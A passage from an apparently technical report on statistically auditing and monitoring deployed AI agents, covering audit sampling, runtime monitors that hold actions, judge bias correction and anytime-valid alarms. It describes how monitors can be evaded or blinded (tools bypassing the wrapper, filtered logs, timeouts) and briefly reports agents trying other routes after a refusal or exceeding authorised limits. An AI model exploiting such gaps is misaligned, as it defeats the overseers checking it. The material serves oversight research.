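5. Record the inclusion probability, the known chance that a given run is selected for audit. Here it is 900/2,000, or 0.45, so each bad run that the auditors find stands for about 2.2 flagged runs. If a second trigger independently sends 20% of its runs to the auditors, a run that sets off both has an inclusion probability of $1-0.55\times0.80=0.56$. These numbers are easy to save at the time and often impossible to reconstruct later.

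If the system stores full detail only when the trigger fires, nobody can audit the other runs afterwards. It should therefore also select some runs at random as they start and keep their full records whether or not the trigger fires. The company needs rules for changing the trigger, and after a change it must not pool runs flagged under the old and new definitions as if they were one population.

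### A thousand reviews for 100,000 sessions

Suppose an agent completes 100,000 sessions (one run each) in a month, 68 of them bad, and the company can afford to audit 1,000. If it picks those 1,000 at random and its auditors recognise every bad session they read, they will find 0.68 bad sessions on average, and none about half the time.

Suppose a trigger fires on 2,000 sessions, and these contain 70% of the bad ones, or about 48. The auditors review 900 of the flagged sessions, chosen at random, and find about 21 bad ones, roughly thirty times as many as the random sample finds, with 100 reviews left over. Dividing 21 by the inclusion probability of 0.45 gives an estimate of 47 bad sessions among the flagged ones, give or take about 15.

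The auditors spend the remaining 100 reviews on sessions drawn at random from the 98,000 that the trigger did not flag. Only about 20 of those 98,000 are bad, so the auditors will almost certainly find none. With no bad sessions in 100 reviews, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3%, or 2,940 of the 98,000 sessions. The data are therefore consistent with anywhere from zero to almost 3,000 unflagged bad sessions that month. If the flagged group contains 47 bad sessions, the trigger may be catching anywhere from fewer than 2% of all bad sessions to every one.

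The company now knows much more about what bad sessions look like and can prevent some of them. But it can't report that the trigger catches 70% of bad sessions, because the auditors don't know how many it misses. Reviewing the remaining 1,100 flagged sessions wouldn't help with that. The auditors need to read unflagged sessions too. To bring the upper bound on bad sessions in that group down to 200, they would have to read about 1,470 of them without finding a bad one. Simulations can help them decide how to divide reviews between the two groups.

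### Recording the steps of a run

The refused-access trigger works only if the log contains the refusal and connects it to the next attempt. *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents A2E, a system that records such connections automatically. It hooks into the points where an agent's software calls a model or a tool, and stores each operation as a *span*, an entry with a start time, an end time, a status, some context and a link to the operation that started it. Reviewers can follow these links from a failed tool call back to the model call that requested it. The paper describes the result as a causal account, but a link shows only which operation started another, not why the model chose that tool.

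In their main comparison, Wang and colleagues ran one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in nine different wrappers on 23 benchmarks. The average share of correct answers across the benchmarks ranged from about 0.42 with the worst wrapper to 0.77 with the best. Measures of planning, tool use and efficiency, some of them scored by a judge, varied more widely. The researchers conclude that correctness alone distinguishes poorly between wrappers. But a gap of 35 percentage points is not small, and the ranges of different measures are difficult to compare. The results better support the more modest claim that wrappers with similar scores can lead an agent to work in quite different ways.

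### Watching an action or holding it

A monitor that reads a span after the tool call has finished can report a problem but cannot prevent it. *Runtime verification*, which checks a running program against a written specification, can be used to prevent problems. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) presents AgenticRV, a runtime verification system for agents, which handles two kinds of event. An *observation event* reports that something has happened and lets the agent carry on. The system emits a *decision event* before an operation and holds the operation until the monitors respond. If the software sends a log entry labelled "before" but proceeds without waiting for a response, the entry is not a decision event and the monitor cannot stop the operation.

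Ferrando proves that holding actions prevents every violation of a safety rule, under four conditions:

- every action with an effect passes through a point where the system can hold it;
- the system handles actions one at a time, so that each check uses the true history;
- the monitor rejects every action that would break the rule;
- a rejection, or a failure of the monitor, really does block the action.

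These requirements are hard to meet in practice. A single tool that bypasses the wrapper violates the first, and a system that lets actions through when a monitor times out violates the last.

Blocking also affects the statistics. A blocked request has no effect on the outside world but is still an attempt, so Ferrando separates attempts from completed effects. A company that counted only completed effects might conclude that its agent had stopped trying to reach forbidden files when in fact the monitor had been blocking it. The agent may also respond to a blocked request by trying another route, so runs with and without blocking are different deployment contexts.

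Ferrando tested the system on a scripted incident-response workflow. The workflow requires approval and a recent checkpoint before any repair, and reports may go only to approved addresses. One monitor checked the timing of approvals and checkpoints, and also relied on a label that marked each report as secret or public. The other read the text and destination of each report. The seven scripted sequences contained 34 tool requests, 6 of them unsafe. With no monitor, all 6 unsafe requests went through. Each monitor alone let 2 through, and the two together stopped all 6. No configuration blocked any of the 28 safe requests.

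The timing monitor missed a report to an unapproved address and a secret report with the wrong label, because it didn't receive the address or the text. The other monitor missed two repairs without valid approval, because it had no history of approvals. These results are good evidence that the parts work together as intended. But Ferrando wrote both the rules and the sequences, and no language model chose the actions, so the counts don't show how many unsafe actions the system would stop in ordinary use. Four further runs, one for each scenario, used a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, and gave the expected outcomes.

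A guarded tool call took only 0.30 milliseconds with no monitors and 1.17 milliseconds with eight. These monitors returned an answer at once, so the figures cover only the surrounding software. A language model that has to read the request before approving it would take far longer.

### How filtering removes evidence

Monitors rarely receive the whole log. Engineers remove fields to protect privacy, and drop events to save time and storage. Ferrando gives a precise condition for when this is harmless. Let $\tau$ and $\tau'$ be two possible histories, $\mathrm{obs}(\tau)$ what remains of a history after filtering, and $b(\tau)$ the correct answer to the monitor's question, for example whether the next action is allowed. The filtered log is sufficient if

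$$\mathrm{obs}(\tau)=\mathrm{obs}(\tau') \;\Rightarrow\; b(\tau)=b(\tau').$$

If two histories look the same after filtering but have different correct answers, no monitor that sees only the filtered log can always be right. A monitor could reject every ambiguous case to be safe, but it would then block some legitimate actions.

Ferrando shows both kinds of error in a second scripted test of eight requests to send a report, six unsafe and two safe. Each report needed approval for its own incident. With complete records, the monitors blocked all the unsafe requests and allowed both safe ones. When Ferrando removed the identifiers linking each event to its incident, approval for incident A appeared to cover a report on incident B, and one unsafe report went out. When the monitor received only the reporting tool's events, which included no approvals, it blocked both safe requests.

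Dropping events can also make a monitor undercount elapsed time. In Ferrando's first test, an approval is valid for six steps, and the monitor counts only the steps it receives. Suppose the agent requests a repair eight steps after approval, but an engineer has filtered out four routine diagnostic steps to reduce load. The approval then appears to be four steps old, so the monitor accepts it even though it has expired.

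The refused-access trigger can never fire if the logger discards failed tool calls, and the company may take the absence of alerts for good behaviour. If the log lacks run identifiers, a refusal in one run and an ordinary request in another may look like a single agent working around the refusal.

### False alarms when a monitor checks every step

Many monitors score a run after each step and raise an alarm if the score is bad enough, rather than looking for a definite event such as a refusal. Each check is another chance of a false alarm. If a good run had a 5% chance of setting off the alarm at each step, independently of the other steps, a good run of ten steps would set it off at least once about 40% of the time.

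Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, control the chance of a false alarm over the whole run. Their method needs a scoring model, which they call a verifier, and a set of finished runs with known outcomes. For scores $S_1,\dots,S_t$ it calculates

$$M_t=\frac{p_0(S_1,\dots,S_t)}{p_1(S_1,\dots,S_t)},$$

where $p_0$ is the probability density of these scores in runs that fail and $p_1$ their density in runs that succeed. A large $M_t$ means that the run so far looks much more like a failure. The method estimates this ratio from one part of the labelled runs. In the other part, it finds the highest value of $M_t$ that each successful run ever reached, and sets the alarm threshold so that only a chosen share of successful runs, $\alpha$, would exceed it. Because the threshold comes from these maxima, the guarantee is *anytime-valid* within a run: it holds however often the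 monitor checks and whenever it stops.

The labelled runs might by chance be unrepresentative, so the guarantee can fail, with a probability $\delta$ that the user chooses. The threshold requires at least $\log\delta/\log(1-\alpha)$ successful runs, and with fewer the alarm never fires. Sadhuka and colleagues assign nine tenths of the overall false-alarm target to $\alpha$ and one tenth to $\delta$. A target of 5% then requires at least 116 successful runs and a target of 1% at least 765, not counting those used to estimate the ratio.

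The researchers tested E-valuator on six sets of mathematics and general questions with three agents, using a fifth of the data for calibration. The table gives the results for HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, with a false-alarm target of 40%. The comparison methods were the raw verifier score, a threshold from a theorem that assumes the ratio is known exactly (randomised Ville), and E-valuator's calibration procedure applied directly to the verifier score.

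| Method | Successful runs flagged | Failing runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier score | 60% | 84% |
| Randomised Ville | 41% | 84% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Calibrated threshold on the verifier score | 12% | 36% |

Of the two methods that met the target, E-valuator caught more failures. Stopping doubtful runs early also saves computation, though some of the stopped runs would have succeeded. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the agent used 84% as many tokens (the units of text a model processes), but its accuracy fell from 57% to 49%. A "failure" in these experiments is a wrong answer. A false-alarm rate near 40% would be too high for live use. The researchers mention detecting unsafe runs as another possible use.

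It isn't clear that the ratio justifies its added complexity. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper, compared E-valuator with a monitor that raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a fixed threshold, calibrated on labelled runs to limit false alarms. On MATH, with answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B, the simple monitor was about as good at finding wrong answers and typically found them about halfway through, much earlier than E-valuator. On two sets of harmful outputs, the simple monitor was again faster, and each method found more of the harm on one set. One variant of E-valuator also exceeded false-alarm limits of 5% and 10% on Mistral-7B.

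Sadhuka and colleagues had found the reverse on MATH, where E-valuator was faster than a calibrated threshold. The two teams used different models and verifiers, which may explain the disagreement, and they also measured speed differently. Schirmer and colleagues averaged it over only the bad runs that each monitor caught, so a monitor that also catches difficult cases late in a run looks slower than one that misses them.

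The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of method. Schirmer and colleagues' monitors found nearly all of the harm when they used a verifier trained to detect it as the text appears, but less than 80% when they used a general safety classifier on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. At a false-alarm target of 30%, replacing the mathematics verifier with the model's own confidence in its words, which requires no extra computation, reduced the share of wrong answers caught from over 90% to about 50%.

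Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms if bad runs are rare. Of the 100,000 sessions in the example, 68 are bad. A monitor that flags 5% of good sessions and 78% of bad ones would flag about 5,050, of which 53 would be bad. The guarantee also applies only if the calibration runs resemble the live ones, so a threshold calibrated in a sandbox may not hold in the company's own systems. Sadhuka and colleagues note that a user can swap the roles of success and failure to limit missed cases instead of false alarms, but this requires at least 116 labelled bad runs for a target of 5%. The company has 21. Its trigger found all of them, so a threshold calibrated on them would carry no guarantee for the kinds of bad run that the trigger misses.

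## Simulated audits: estimating how often a behaviour occurs

The company's auditors found 21 bad sessions but could not tell how many their trigger had missed among the other 98,000. A judge, unlike the auditors, could score all 100,000 sessions. However, judges make mistakes, and when bad sessions are rare, even a low error rate can produce more mistakes than there are bad sessions. Epidemiologists have long had a way to correct for this, but it works only if the judge errs as often on the sessions being counted as on the sessions used to measure its error rate.

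### Correcting a judge's count

A judge's *sensitivity*, $s$, is the share of bad sessions that it labels bad. Its *specificity*, $t$, is the share of good sessions that it labels good. The correction is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from a 1978 paper on medical screening and has the same form as Srivastava's correction for probes. If the judge flags a share $q$ of all sessions, the estimated prevalence is

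$$\theta=\frac{q+t-1}{s+t-1}.$$

Suppose the company measures a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99 in its sandbox, but the judge's specificity in live use is 0.98. The judge then flags about 2,050 of the 100,000 sessions, and the formula gives an estimate of about 1,330 bad sessions, when the true number is 68. If instead the specificity stays at 0.99 and the sensitivity halves to 0.40 in live use, the estimate is 34.

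Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, a conference paper, work out this error in general. If $s_0$ and $t_0$ are the rates from the calibration data and $s^*$ and $t^*$ the true rates in the new context, then with enough data the estimate is off by

$$B=\frac{\theta(s^*-s_0)+(1-\theta)(t_0-t^*)}{s_0+t_0-1}.$$

When a behaviour is rare, $1-\theta$ is close to 1, so a small change in the false-alarm rate affects the estimate far more than a large change in sensitivity.

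### How a judge's errors change with the trajectory

The best-known data on this come from Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*. Experts reviewed 1,302 trajectories of web agents and recorded, among other things, whether each agent had completed its task. Ameur and colleagues report how often three judges recognised a successful run as successful:

| Judge | Shortest third of trajectories | Longest third, including runs that hit the step limit |
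|---|---|---|
| AER | 84.0% | 18.2% |
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 87.6% | 47.7% |

These figures come from an earlier analysis of the benchmark's public data, which Ameur and colleagues did not name or rerun. In Lù and colleagues' own results, their GPT-4o judge recognised 94.6% of the successes on WorkArena, a set of basic office-software tasks, but only 55.8% on WorkArena++, where each task combines several subtasks. That fits a decline with length, but the harder tasks also differ in other ways, so neither comparison shows that length itself causes the errors.

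Automatic evaluators also did worse on longer inputs in other benchmarks. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), their accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply above 32,000, where several did worse than chance. In *StepShield* (2026), the rate at which a judge caught rogue agents early fell from 0.71 on runs of 3–8 steps to 0.47 on runs of 15–20.

Detection also depends on what the judge is shown. *trajectory-judge* (2026) found that a judge shown only the outcome detected 34% of the runs in which an agent had used the wrong tool, while judges that reviewed the steps detected all of them.

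An agent's habits can also distort a judge's estimate of its success rate. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, had four recent models judge customer-service conversations by two older agents, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The service policy said that an agent should not call a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, but the benchmark's scoring ignored it. On the retail tasks, GPT-4o's true success rate was 9 points lower than Claude's, but one judge, GPT-6 Sol, rated it 17.8 points higher. Nearly a third of that judge's reasons for rejecting Claude's successful conversations cited the rule. The judge was arguably applying the policy correctly, but its ratings did not measure success as the benchmark defined it.

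Li also tested whether a correction measured on one agent works for the next. In 60 comparisons between versions of coding agents, the average error was 3.8 percentage points with the judge's raw verdicts and 19.5 points after correction with the older version's error rates. The denominator $s+t-1$ was typically 0.19 to 0.38 for these judges, so the correction multiplied every change in their error rates by roughly three to five. Sampling noise explains some of the increase in error, but the increase was much smaller for simulated judges with the same error rates for every agent. On AgentRewardBench, the correction raised the error from 4.3 to 6.7 points.

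*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) seems to contradict this, because calibration on the same benchmark improved predictions for agents left out of the calibration data in all eight cases. But this test scored predictions for individual runs. Replacing a hard yes or no with a probability usually improves these predictions' scores, and can do so even when the estimated total remains wrong.

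### Adding audits to a prediction

Ameur and colleagues recommend auditing a random sample of the runs whose prevalence is in question, and using the judge only as a starting point. Statisticians call the method augmented inverse-probability weighting, and it is much older than language models. It can be built up in four steps:

1. Give every run $i$ a prediction $m_i$ between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be bad. The prediction may use the judge's verdict, the run's length, its tools or anything else in the log.

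2. Average the predictions. If $Y_i$ is 1 for a bad run and 0 for a good one, this average misses the true prevalence by the average of $Y_i-m_i$, which nobody knows without auditing every run.

3. Audit each run with a known inclusion probability $\varphi_i$, and calculate $Y_i-m_i$ for the audited runs.

4. Divide each of these errors by $\varphi_i$, because a run with a one-in-four chance of an audit has to stand for four runs, and add the result to that run's prediction.

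With $R_i=1$ for an audited run and 0 for any other, the estimate for $n$ runs is

$$\hat\theta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[m_i+\frac{R_i}{\varphi_i}(Y_i-m_i)\right].$$

For example, the judge might wrongly assign $m_i=0.1$ to a bad run whose audit probability is 0.25. The run contributes 0.1 if it isn't audited, which happens three times out of four, and $0.1+0.9/0.25=3.7$ if it is. Its average contribution is $0.75\times0.1+0.25\times3.7=1$, the correct value for a bad run. In general, the average is $m_i+\varphi_i(Y_i-m_i)/\varphi_i=Y_i$. The prediction cancels, so it can be badly wrong without biasing the estimate.

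This works only if every run has some chance of being audited, those chances are known, and no run's audit influences its own prediction. To meet the last condition, Ameur and colleagues divide the runs into groups and predict each group with a model fitted to the others. If every run is equally likely to be audited, the formula is close to the simpler one in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), which is the judge's average minus its average error in the audited sample.

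A good prediction still makes the estimate more precise. With independent audits of fixed probability and fixed predictions, the variance that comes from auditing only some runs is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1-\varphi_i}{\varphi_i}(Y_i-m_i)^2 .$$

The worst contributions come from bad runs that the judge confidently cleared and that had little chance of an audit.

### A test with four simulated agents

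Ameur and colleagues compared the methods on four agents in a semi-synthetic benchmark, where they knew the true success rates and could measure each method's error exactly. They repeated the test 250 times. The transported correction uses the Rogan–Gladen formula with error rates taken from other trajectories. They gave it the judge's exact average error rates in the calibration population, so its remaining bias came from applying those rates to different agents, and a larger calibration sample would not have removed it.

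| Method | Largest bias for any agent | Mean absolute error | 95% intervals that contained the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transported correction | 0.245 | 0.168 | 1.6% |
| Random audit, equal probabilities | below 0.003 | 0.023 | 93.9% |
| Random audit, more reviews where the outcome is less certain | below 0.003 | 0.021 | 95.0% |

A bias of 0.245 would make a 50% success rate look like roughly 25% or 75%. The transported correction never ranked the four agents in the right order.

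As a possible fix, the researchers also simulated measuring the judge's errors separately for each of 48 kinds of trajectory, defined by length, task family and amount of tool use. With 600 calibration labels, only 21% of the runs of interest were of a kind with enough labels, and the mean error was 0.188. With 4,800 labels, the mean error was still 0.077. Randomly auditing 12% of the runs reduced it to about 0.02. The comparison doesn't show which method needs fewer labels, because the paper doesn't report how many runs that 12% represents.

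The low bias of random audits follows from the algebra above, so the simulation mainly confirms that the researchers' version of the method works. The bias of 0.245 depends on how much they made the judge's errors vary and the agents differ, so it shows that a large bias is possible but not that it is typical. The simulation also assumes that the audit labels are correct and that the judge's errors depend only on a trajectory's outcome and recorded features. Ameur and colleagues acknowledge that the method still needs testing on real agents with live judges.

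Li's data provide part of such a test, since the judge verdicts were real and only the drawing of the audit sample was simulated. With 80 audited tasks, about 94% of the intervals contained the true difference between two agent versions, compared with 80% of the intervals based on the judge alone. However, the judge did little to reduce the auditing needed. The intervals were 14.9 points wide without it, 14.2 points wide with a version of the method that gives a poor judge less weight, and 19.8 points wide when the judge's verdicts had full weight. Comparing two similar versions is hard for a judge, and it may help more when estimating a single prevalence.

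### When calibration data are missing

If nobody has labelled any runs of a certain kind and an audit is impossible, Ameur and colleagues recommend reporting a range. Let $\nu$ be the part of the prevalence that comes from kinds of run with usable calibration data, and let $\rho$ be the share of runs that are of other kinds. Anywhere from none to all of those other runs might show the behaviour, so the prevalence lies between $\nu$ and $\nu+\rho$. In their example, $\nu$ is 0.445 and $\rho$ is 0.20, so the range is 0.445 to 0.645, which contains the true value of 0.525. Extrapolating from short trajectories gave 0.431, which is outside the range.

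For rare behaviour, such ranges are often too wide to be useful. If 1% of the company's sessions (1,000 sessions) involve a tool that no calibration run used, anywhere from none to all of them could be bad.

The correction also breaks down if a monitor flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) found this with a food-ordering agent. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in a batch of 100 test conversations, but the automatic quality gate had passed every conversation. With $s=0$ and $t=1$, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives zero divided by zero. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the model behind the gate did write 114 notes about mishandled carts and order confirmations, but it had no suitable category for them and scored 113 under "brand voice". The developers had not connected these scores to the gate.

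If three judges err independently, the pattern of their agreements is enough to work out how accurate each one is without human auditors. In practice, though, judges often make the same mistakes. When Ameur and colleagues simulated increasingly similar errors, the mean error of the three-judge estimate rose from 0.009 to 0.034, while a 10% random audit kept the mean error below 0.01.

### Dividing a thousand reviews

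The company can now choose how to divide its 1,000 reviews between the 2,000 flagged sessions, of which 48 are bad, and the 98,000 unflagged ones, of which 20 are bad. To estimate the total as precisely as possible, it should give each group reviews in proportion to

$$N\sqrt{p(1-p)},$$

where $N$ is the group's size and $p$ the share of bad sessions in it. This rule is called Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. It gives 306 for the flagged group and 1,400 for the unflagged group, so the best split is about 179 to 821. This nearly reverses the split of 900 to 100 that the company used to find cases.

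| Reviews of flagged and unflagged sessions | Bad sessions found, on average | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 900 and 100 | about 21 | 140 |
| 20 and 980 (in proportion to group size) | 0.7 | 81 |
| 179 and 821 (Neyman) | 4.5 | 53 |

If auditors review only 100 unflagged sessions, each represents 980, so a single bad one would add 980 to the estimate, compared with about 119 if they review 821. But with the 821 reviews, the auditors find far fewer bad sessions to learn from, so a company that mainly wants to fix problems should keep the original split.

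Even the best split leaves a standard error of 53 on a true total of 68. About 85% of the time, the auditors will find no bad session among the 821 unflagged sessions they review, and the estimate will omit the 20 bad sessions that weren't flagged. When they do find one, the estimate will usually be much too high. These errors cancel over many repetitions, so the method is unbiased, but that helps little with only one month of data. The company would do better to report the flagged and unflagged groups separately. If the auditors find nothing in 821 unflagged sessions, the 95% upper bound for that group is about 360 bad sessions, down from almost 3,000 with 100 reviews.

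A judge can make the estimate more precise even if its own count is unreliable. Suppose it marks 980 of the unflagged sessions as suspicious, including 16 of the 20 bad ones. More than 98% of the marked sessions are false alarms. But if the company treats all 980 as a third group and applies the same rule, the standard error falls from 53 to about 32.

Neyman's rule requires the rates that the company is trying to estimate, so Ameur and colleagues suggest estimating them with a random pilot audit and using the results to plan the main audit. When the behaviour is rare, a pilot of 100 unflagged sessions would almost certainly contain no instances of it, and the rule would then assign that group no further reviews. Their version therefore sets a minimum inclusion probability for every run. The pilot's benefit was small in their simulations, where equal probabilities gave a variance only 7.7%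 above the optimum. The company's two groups differ much more, and reviewing them in proportion to their size would more than double the variance. All these figures assume that the company calculates its estimate once, at the end of the month, since repeated checking requires wider intervals.

*ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether agents stay within authorised limits, sampled flagged and cleared runs at different rates, using real trajectories. An expert reviewed 100 failing runs, 50 that the judge had flagged and 50 it had cleared, and the researchers weighted the results to represent all failing runs. The expert confirmed 36 violations, all in flagged runs, so they reported a sensitivity of 100%. But even with no violations found in the 50 cleared runs, the violation rate among all cleared runs could be as high as about 6%. If cleared runs greatly outnumber flagged ones, the true sensitivity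 could be well below 100%.

### When the auditors are wrong

Random audits remove the judge's bias but not the auditors' own. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) defines its target as the average of the labels humans would give, which is all any audit can estimate. In AgentRewardBench, when two experts reviewed the same run, they agreed 89.3% of the time on whether the agent had succeeded.

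When a behaviour is rare, auditors' false alarms distort the estimate more than missed cases do. If the company's auditors miss a fifth of the bad sessions they read, the estimate falls on average from 68 to 54. If they catch every bad session but wrongly mark 0.5% of the good ones as bad, it rises to about 570. Auditors mark few sessions as bad, so a colleague can check all of those with little extra work. In one review of the food-ordering agent, a sceptical second check confirmed only 85 of 147 suspected problems.

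Human reviewers' errors also distort measurements of a judge's accuracy. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that comparing a judge with a fallible reviewer measures how often the two agree, not how often the judge is right. The paper gives a correction for cases where the reviewer's error rates are known and the two err independently given the true answer. That independence is doubtful in audits of agents, because if the log falsely states that a manager approved an order, it could mislead both the judge and the reviewer.

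Automatic reference labels have the same weakness. Li used software tests to decide whether a coding agent had succeeded, then had another model, GPT-5.5, examine some of the disputed cases. GPT-5.5 disagreed with the tests on 23% of the failed patches that most judges had accepted, and on 49% of the successful patches that most had rejected. GPT-5.5 may share the judges' mistakes, so these figures do not establish which labels were correct. When Li allowed for the disputed labels, the judges' estimated rates of accepting failed patches fell by only two to four percentage points, which suggests that most of the judges' apparent errors were real.

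## Revising the monitoring design while it runs

The estimates so far assume that the company sets its plan in advance, audits for a month and does the calculation once. In practice, auditors see new verdicts every day, and after a bad week they may want to read more runs, adjust a trigger or add a behaviour to their list. They can make any of these changes without invalidating their conclusions, but what they must settle or write down beforehand depends on the change.

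### What may change

| Revision | What may depend on earlier results | What to fix or log beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Review rate | The chance of auditing runs still to come | A minimum rate, the alarm threshold, and each run's inclusion probability |
| Triggers | Which events flag a run from now on | A version number, a start date, and a random sample that ignores the trigger |
| Categories of behaviour | What auditors look for and how they define it | The wording, some worked examples, and full records of a random sample of runs |

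The review rate is the easiest part of the design to change. Auditors who find two bad runs on Monday may audit 10% of Tuesday's runs instead of 1%. They must choose the new rate before anyone knows the verdicts on those runs, and log it, because the inverse-probability weights depend on it. The minimum inclusion probability that Ameur and colleagues recommend has to be in place before monitoring starts.

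Engineers can revise a trigger at any time, but each version flags a different set of runs. If they narrow it, the share of flagged runs that are bad may rise from 2% to 10% even if the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. A random sample of all runs, drawn regardless of the trigger, estimates the overall rate of bad runs the same way before and after the revision.

Redefining a category changes the quantity the company is estimating. Suppose "split orders" is widened to include orders that the agent divides between two suppliers. More runs now count as bad, and no weighting can convert the old counts into new ones. Auditors have to reread the old runs under the new definition, which is possible only if the company kept the full records.

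In *CIRCLE*, Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027) make revising the monitoring design a regular part of evaluation. Their framework has six stages, and evaluators use findings from the last, continuous monitoring, to revise the concepts, scenarios and metrics they started with. In their example, a school that worries about over-reliance on a chatbot keeps checking how teachers and pupils use it as the curriculum and the classes change. They also ask evaluators to document every departure from the plan, so that later analysts can interpret the results. They have not tested the framework empirically, and the statistical rules for revising a design come from other work.

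### Why repeated checking misleads

An ordinary 95% confidence interval has about a 5% chance of missing the true value if the auditors calculate it once, at a time they chose in advance. If they recalculate it every day and stop when it looks decisive, they tend to stop when chance has pushed the estimate unusually far from the truth.

Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 streams of 3,000 runs each and checked the confidence intervals after every run. Ordinary intervals contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the streams, compared with 99.5% for an anytime-valid method. Some of these failures may come from the earliest checks, since ordinary intervals are unreliable in small samples even when checked only once. The anytime-valid intervals were wider on average at the end of the streams because they have to remain valid whenever they are checked.

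### A bet against "at most 1% bad"

The anytime-valid method works like a bet. Suppose the company claims that each run has at most a 1% chance of being bad. An auditor starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 20.8 after every bad run and by 0.8 after every good one, and raises an alarm the first time the score reaches 20.

These factors come from a formula that Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, uses for audited runs:

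$$1+\lambda(Y-\tau).$$

Here $Y$ is 1 for a bad run and 0 for a good one, $\tau=0.01$ is the claimed limit, and $\lambda=20$ is the stake. If exactly 1% of runs are bad, the average factor is $0.01\times20.8+0.99\times0.8=1$, so the auditor neither gains nor loses on average. Jean Ville proved that the product in such a fair bet has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The false-alarm risk is therefore at most 5% over the monitor's whole life, however often anyone checks it.

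| Audited run | Verdict | Factor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 2 | Good | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 3 | Bad | 20.8 | 13.31 |
| 4 | Good | 0.8 | 10.65 |
| 5 | Good | 0.8 | 8.52 |
| 6 | Bad | 20.8 | 177.21 (alarm) |

The second bad run raises the alarm. A bad first run would have raised it alone, and the chance of a bad first run is 1% when the claim is only just true. The alarm stands even if the product later falls below 20.

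The stake determines which problems the bet can find. A stake of 20 works best when about 21% of runs are bad, and at a rate of 20% the alarm sounds after about ten audits on average. If 3% of runs are bad, the claim is still false, but the product shrinks in the long run and the alarm will probably never sound. A stake of 2 gives factors of 2.98 and 0.98, and can detect a 3% rate in somewhat more than 200 audits on average. Since nobody knows the true rate in advance, Ameur and colleagues run the bet with several stakes at once and average the products. They fix the list of stakes before monitoring starts, because picking the most successful one afterwards would break the guarantee.

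Repeating the bet against every possible rate, and keeping the rates whose average product is still below 20, gives an interval instead of an alarm. Betting on weighted audit results allows audit probabilities to vary between runs. Runs with a low audit probability carry large weights, so the lowest audit probability limits the size of the bets.

The alarm and the interval need different assumptions. The interval requires a stable prevalence, so Ameur and colleagues' guarantee no longer applies if someone updates the agent. Cao's alarm allows the runs to change in any way, provided the chance of the next run being bad never exceeds 1%. A nightly batch of unusual orders with a 5% bad rate would break that condition even if the monthly average stayed below 1%. In this simple form, the auditors must also decide, before they see a run, whether to audit it. Otherwise they might pick suspicious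 runs and treat them as typical.

Each category needs its own bet. To keep the total false-alarm risk for ten categories at 5%, the company must raise every threshold from 20 to 200. Alternatively, it could set the threshold at 40 for the first category, 80 for the second, 160 for the third, and so on, which keeps the total risk below 5% however many categories it adds later. A bet on a new category starts at 1 and leaves out the runs that suggested the category.

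### Detecting a change

A product that covers the whole history reacts slowly to a recent rise in bad runs. After 100 good runs in a row, the product has fallen to about 0.0000000002. If a fifth of the runs after that are bad, the alarm takes about sixty audits instead of ten.

Cao therefore studies detectors that restart. In one, the product resets to 1 before the next run whenever it has fallen below 1. Every restart adds another chance of a false alarm, so the risk over the monitor's whole life is no longer limited, but the risk within the first $m$ runs is at most $m/A$, where $A$ is the threshold. To keep that risk to at most 5% for 1,000 runs, the company must raise the threshold from 20 to 20,000. With a stake of 20, four bad runs with up to ten good ones between them would then raise the alarm.

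Auditors who read only some runs also lose time waiting for the next audit. Suppose the rate of bad runs jumps to 5%, the claimed limit is 1% and the threshold is 20,000. By Cao's formula, the auditors need about 240 runs to gather enough evidence, even if they read every run after the change. If they normally read one run in 100 and switch to reading every run once trouble appears, a change just after an audit adds a wait of about 100 runs. If they kept reading one run in 100, collecting 240 verdicts would take 24,000 runs.

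Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, raises the review rate automatically as evidence accumulates. If the minimum rate is $\pi_0$ and the product so far is $W$, the next item's chance of review is

$$\pi_0+(1-\pi_0)\min(W/A,\,1).$$

With a minimum of 2%, the review rate is 51% when the product is halfway to the threshold. Varying the rate this way is legitimate because it depends only on past results. In Li's tests, varying the rate cost 21–28% as much as having an expensive judge score everything, compared with 43% for a fixed 30% sample. But it took longer to detect a drop in quality, and it was no better at detecting the faintest drops than a fixed sample of the same cost.

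Auditors can shorten the wait by using data the company already has, such as the size of every order and the tools used in every run. A sudden shift in these could trigger intensive auditing at once. Cao proves that such a rule can avoid the wait when a harmful change also shifts the inputs. Alarms must still be based on audit verdicts, because many shifts are harmless. In one of Cao's examples, a model that predicts income from US census data is moved from California to other places. Its error rate falls from 17.1% to 14.9% in Washington, DC, and rises to 27.8% in South Dakota, although the inputs shift by similar amounts. After a harmless shift, following Cao's rule meant collecting nearly every label, so a company that uses it needs a plan for when the auditors run out of time.

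After an alarm, the old error rates may no longer apply. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that monitors may have to suspend guarantees based on earlier calibration and rebuild them under the new conditions. To rebuild them, the company has to find out what changed.

### Has the agent changed, or the judge?

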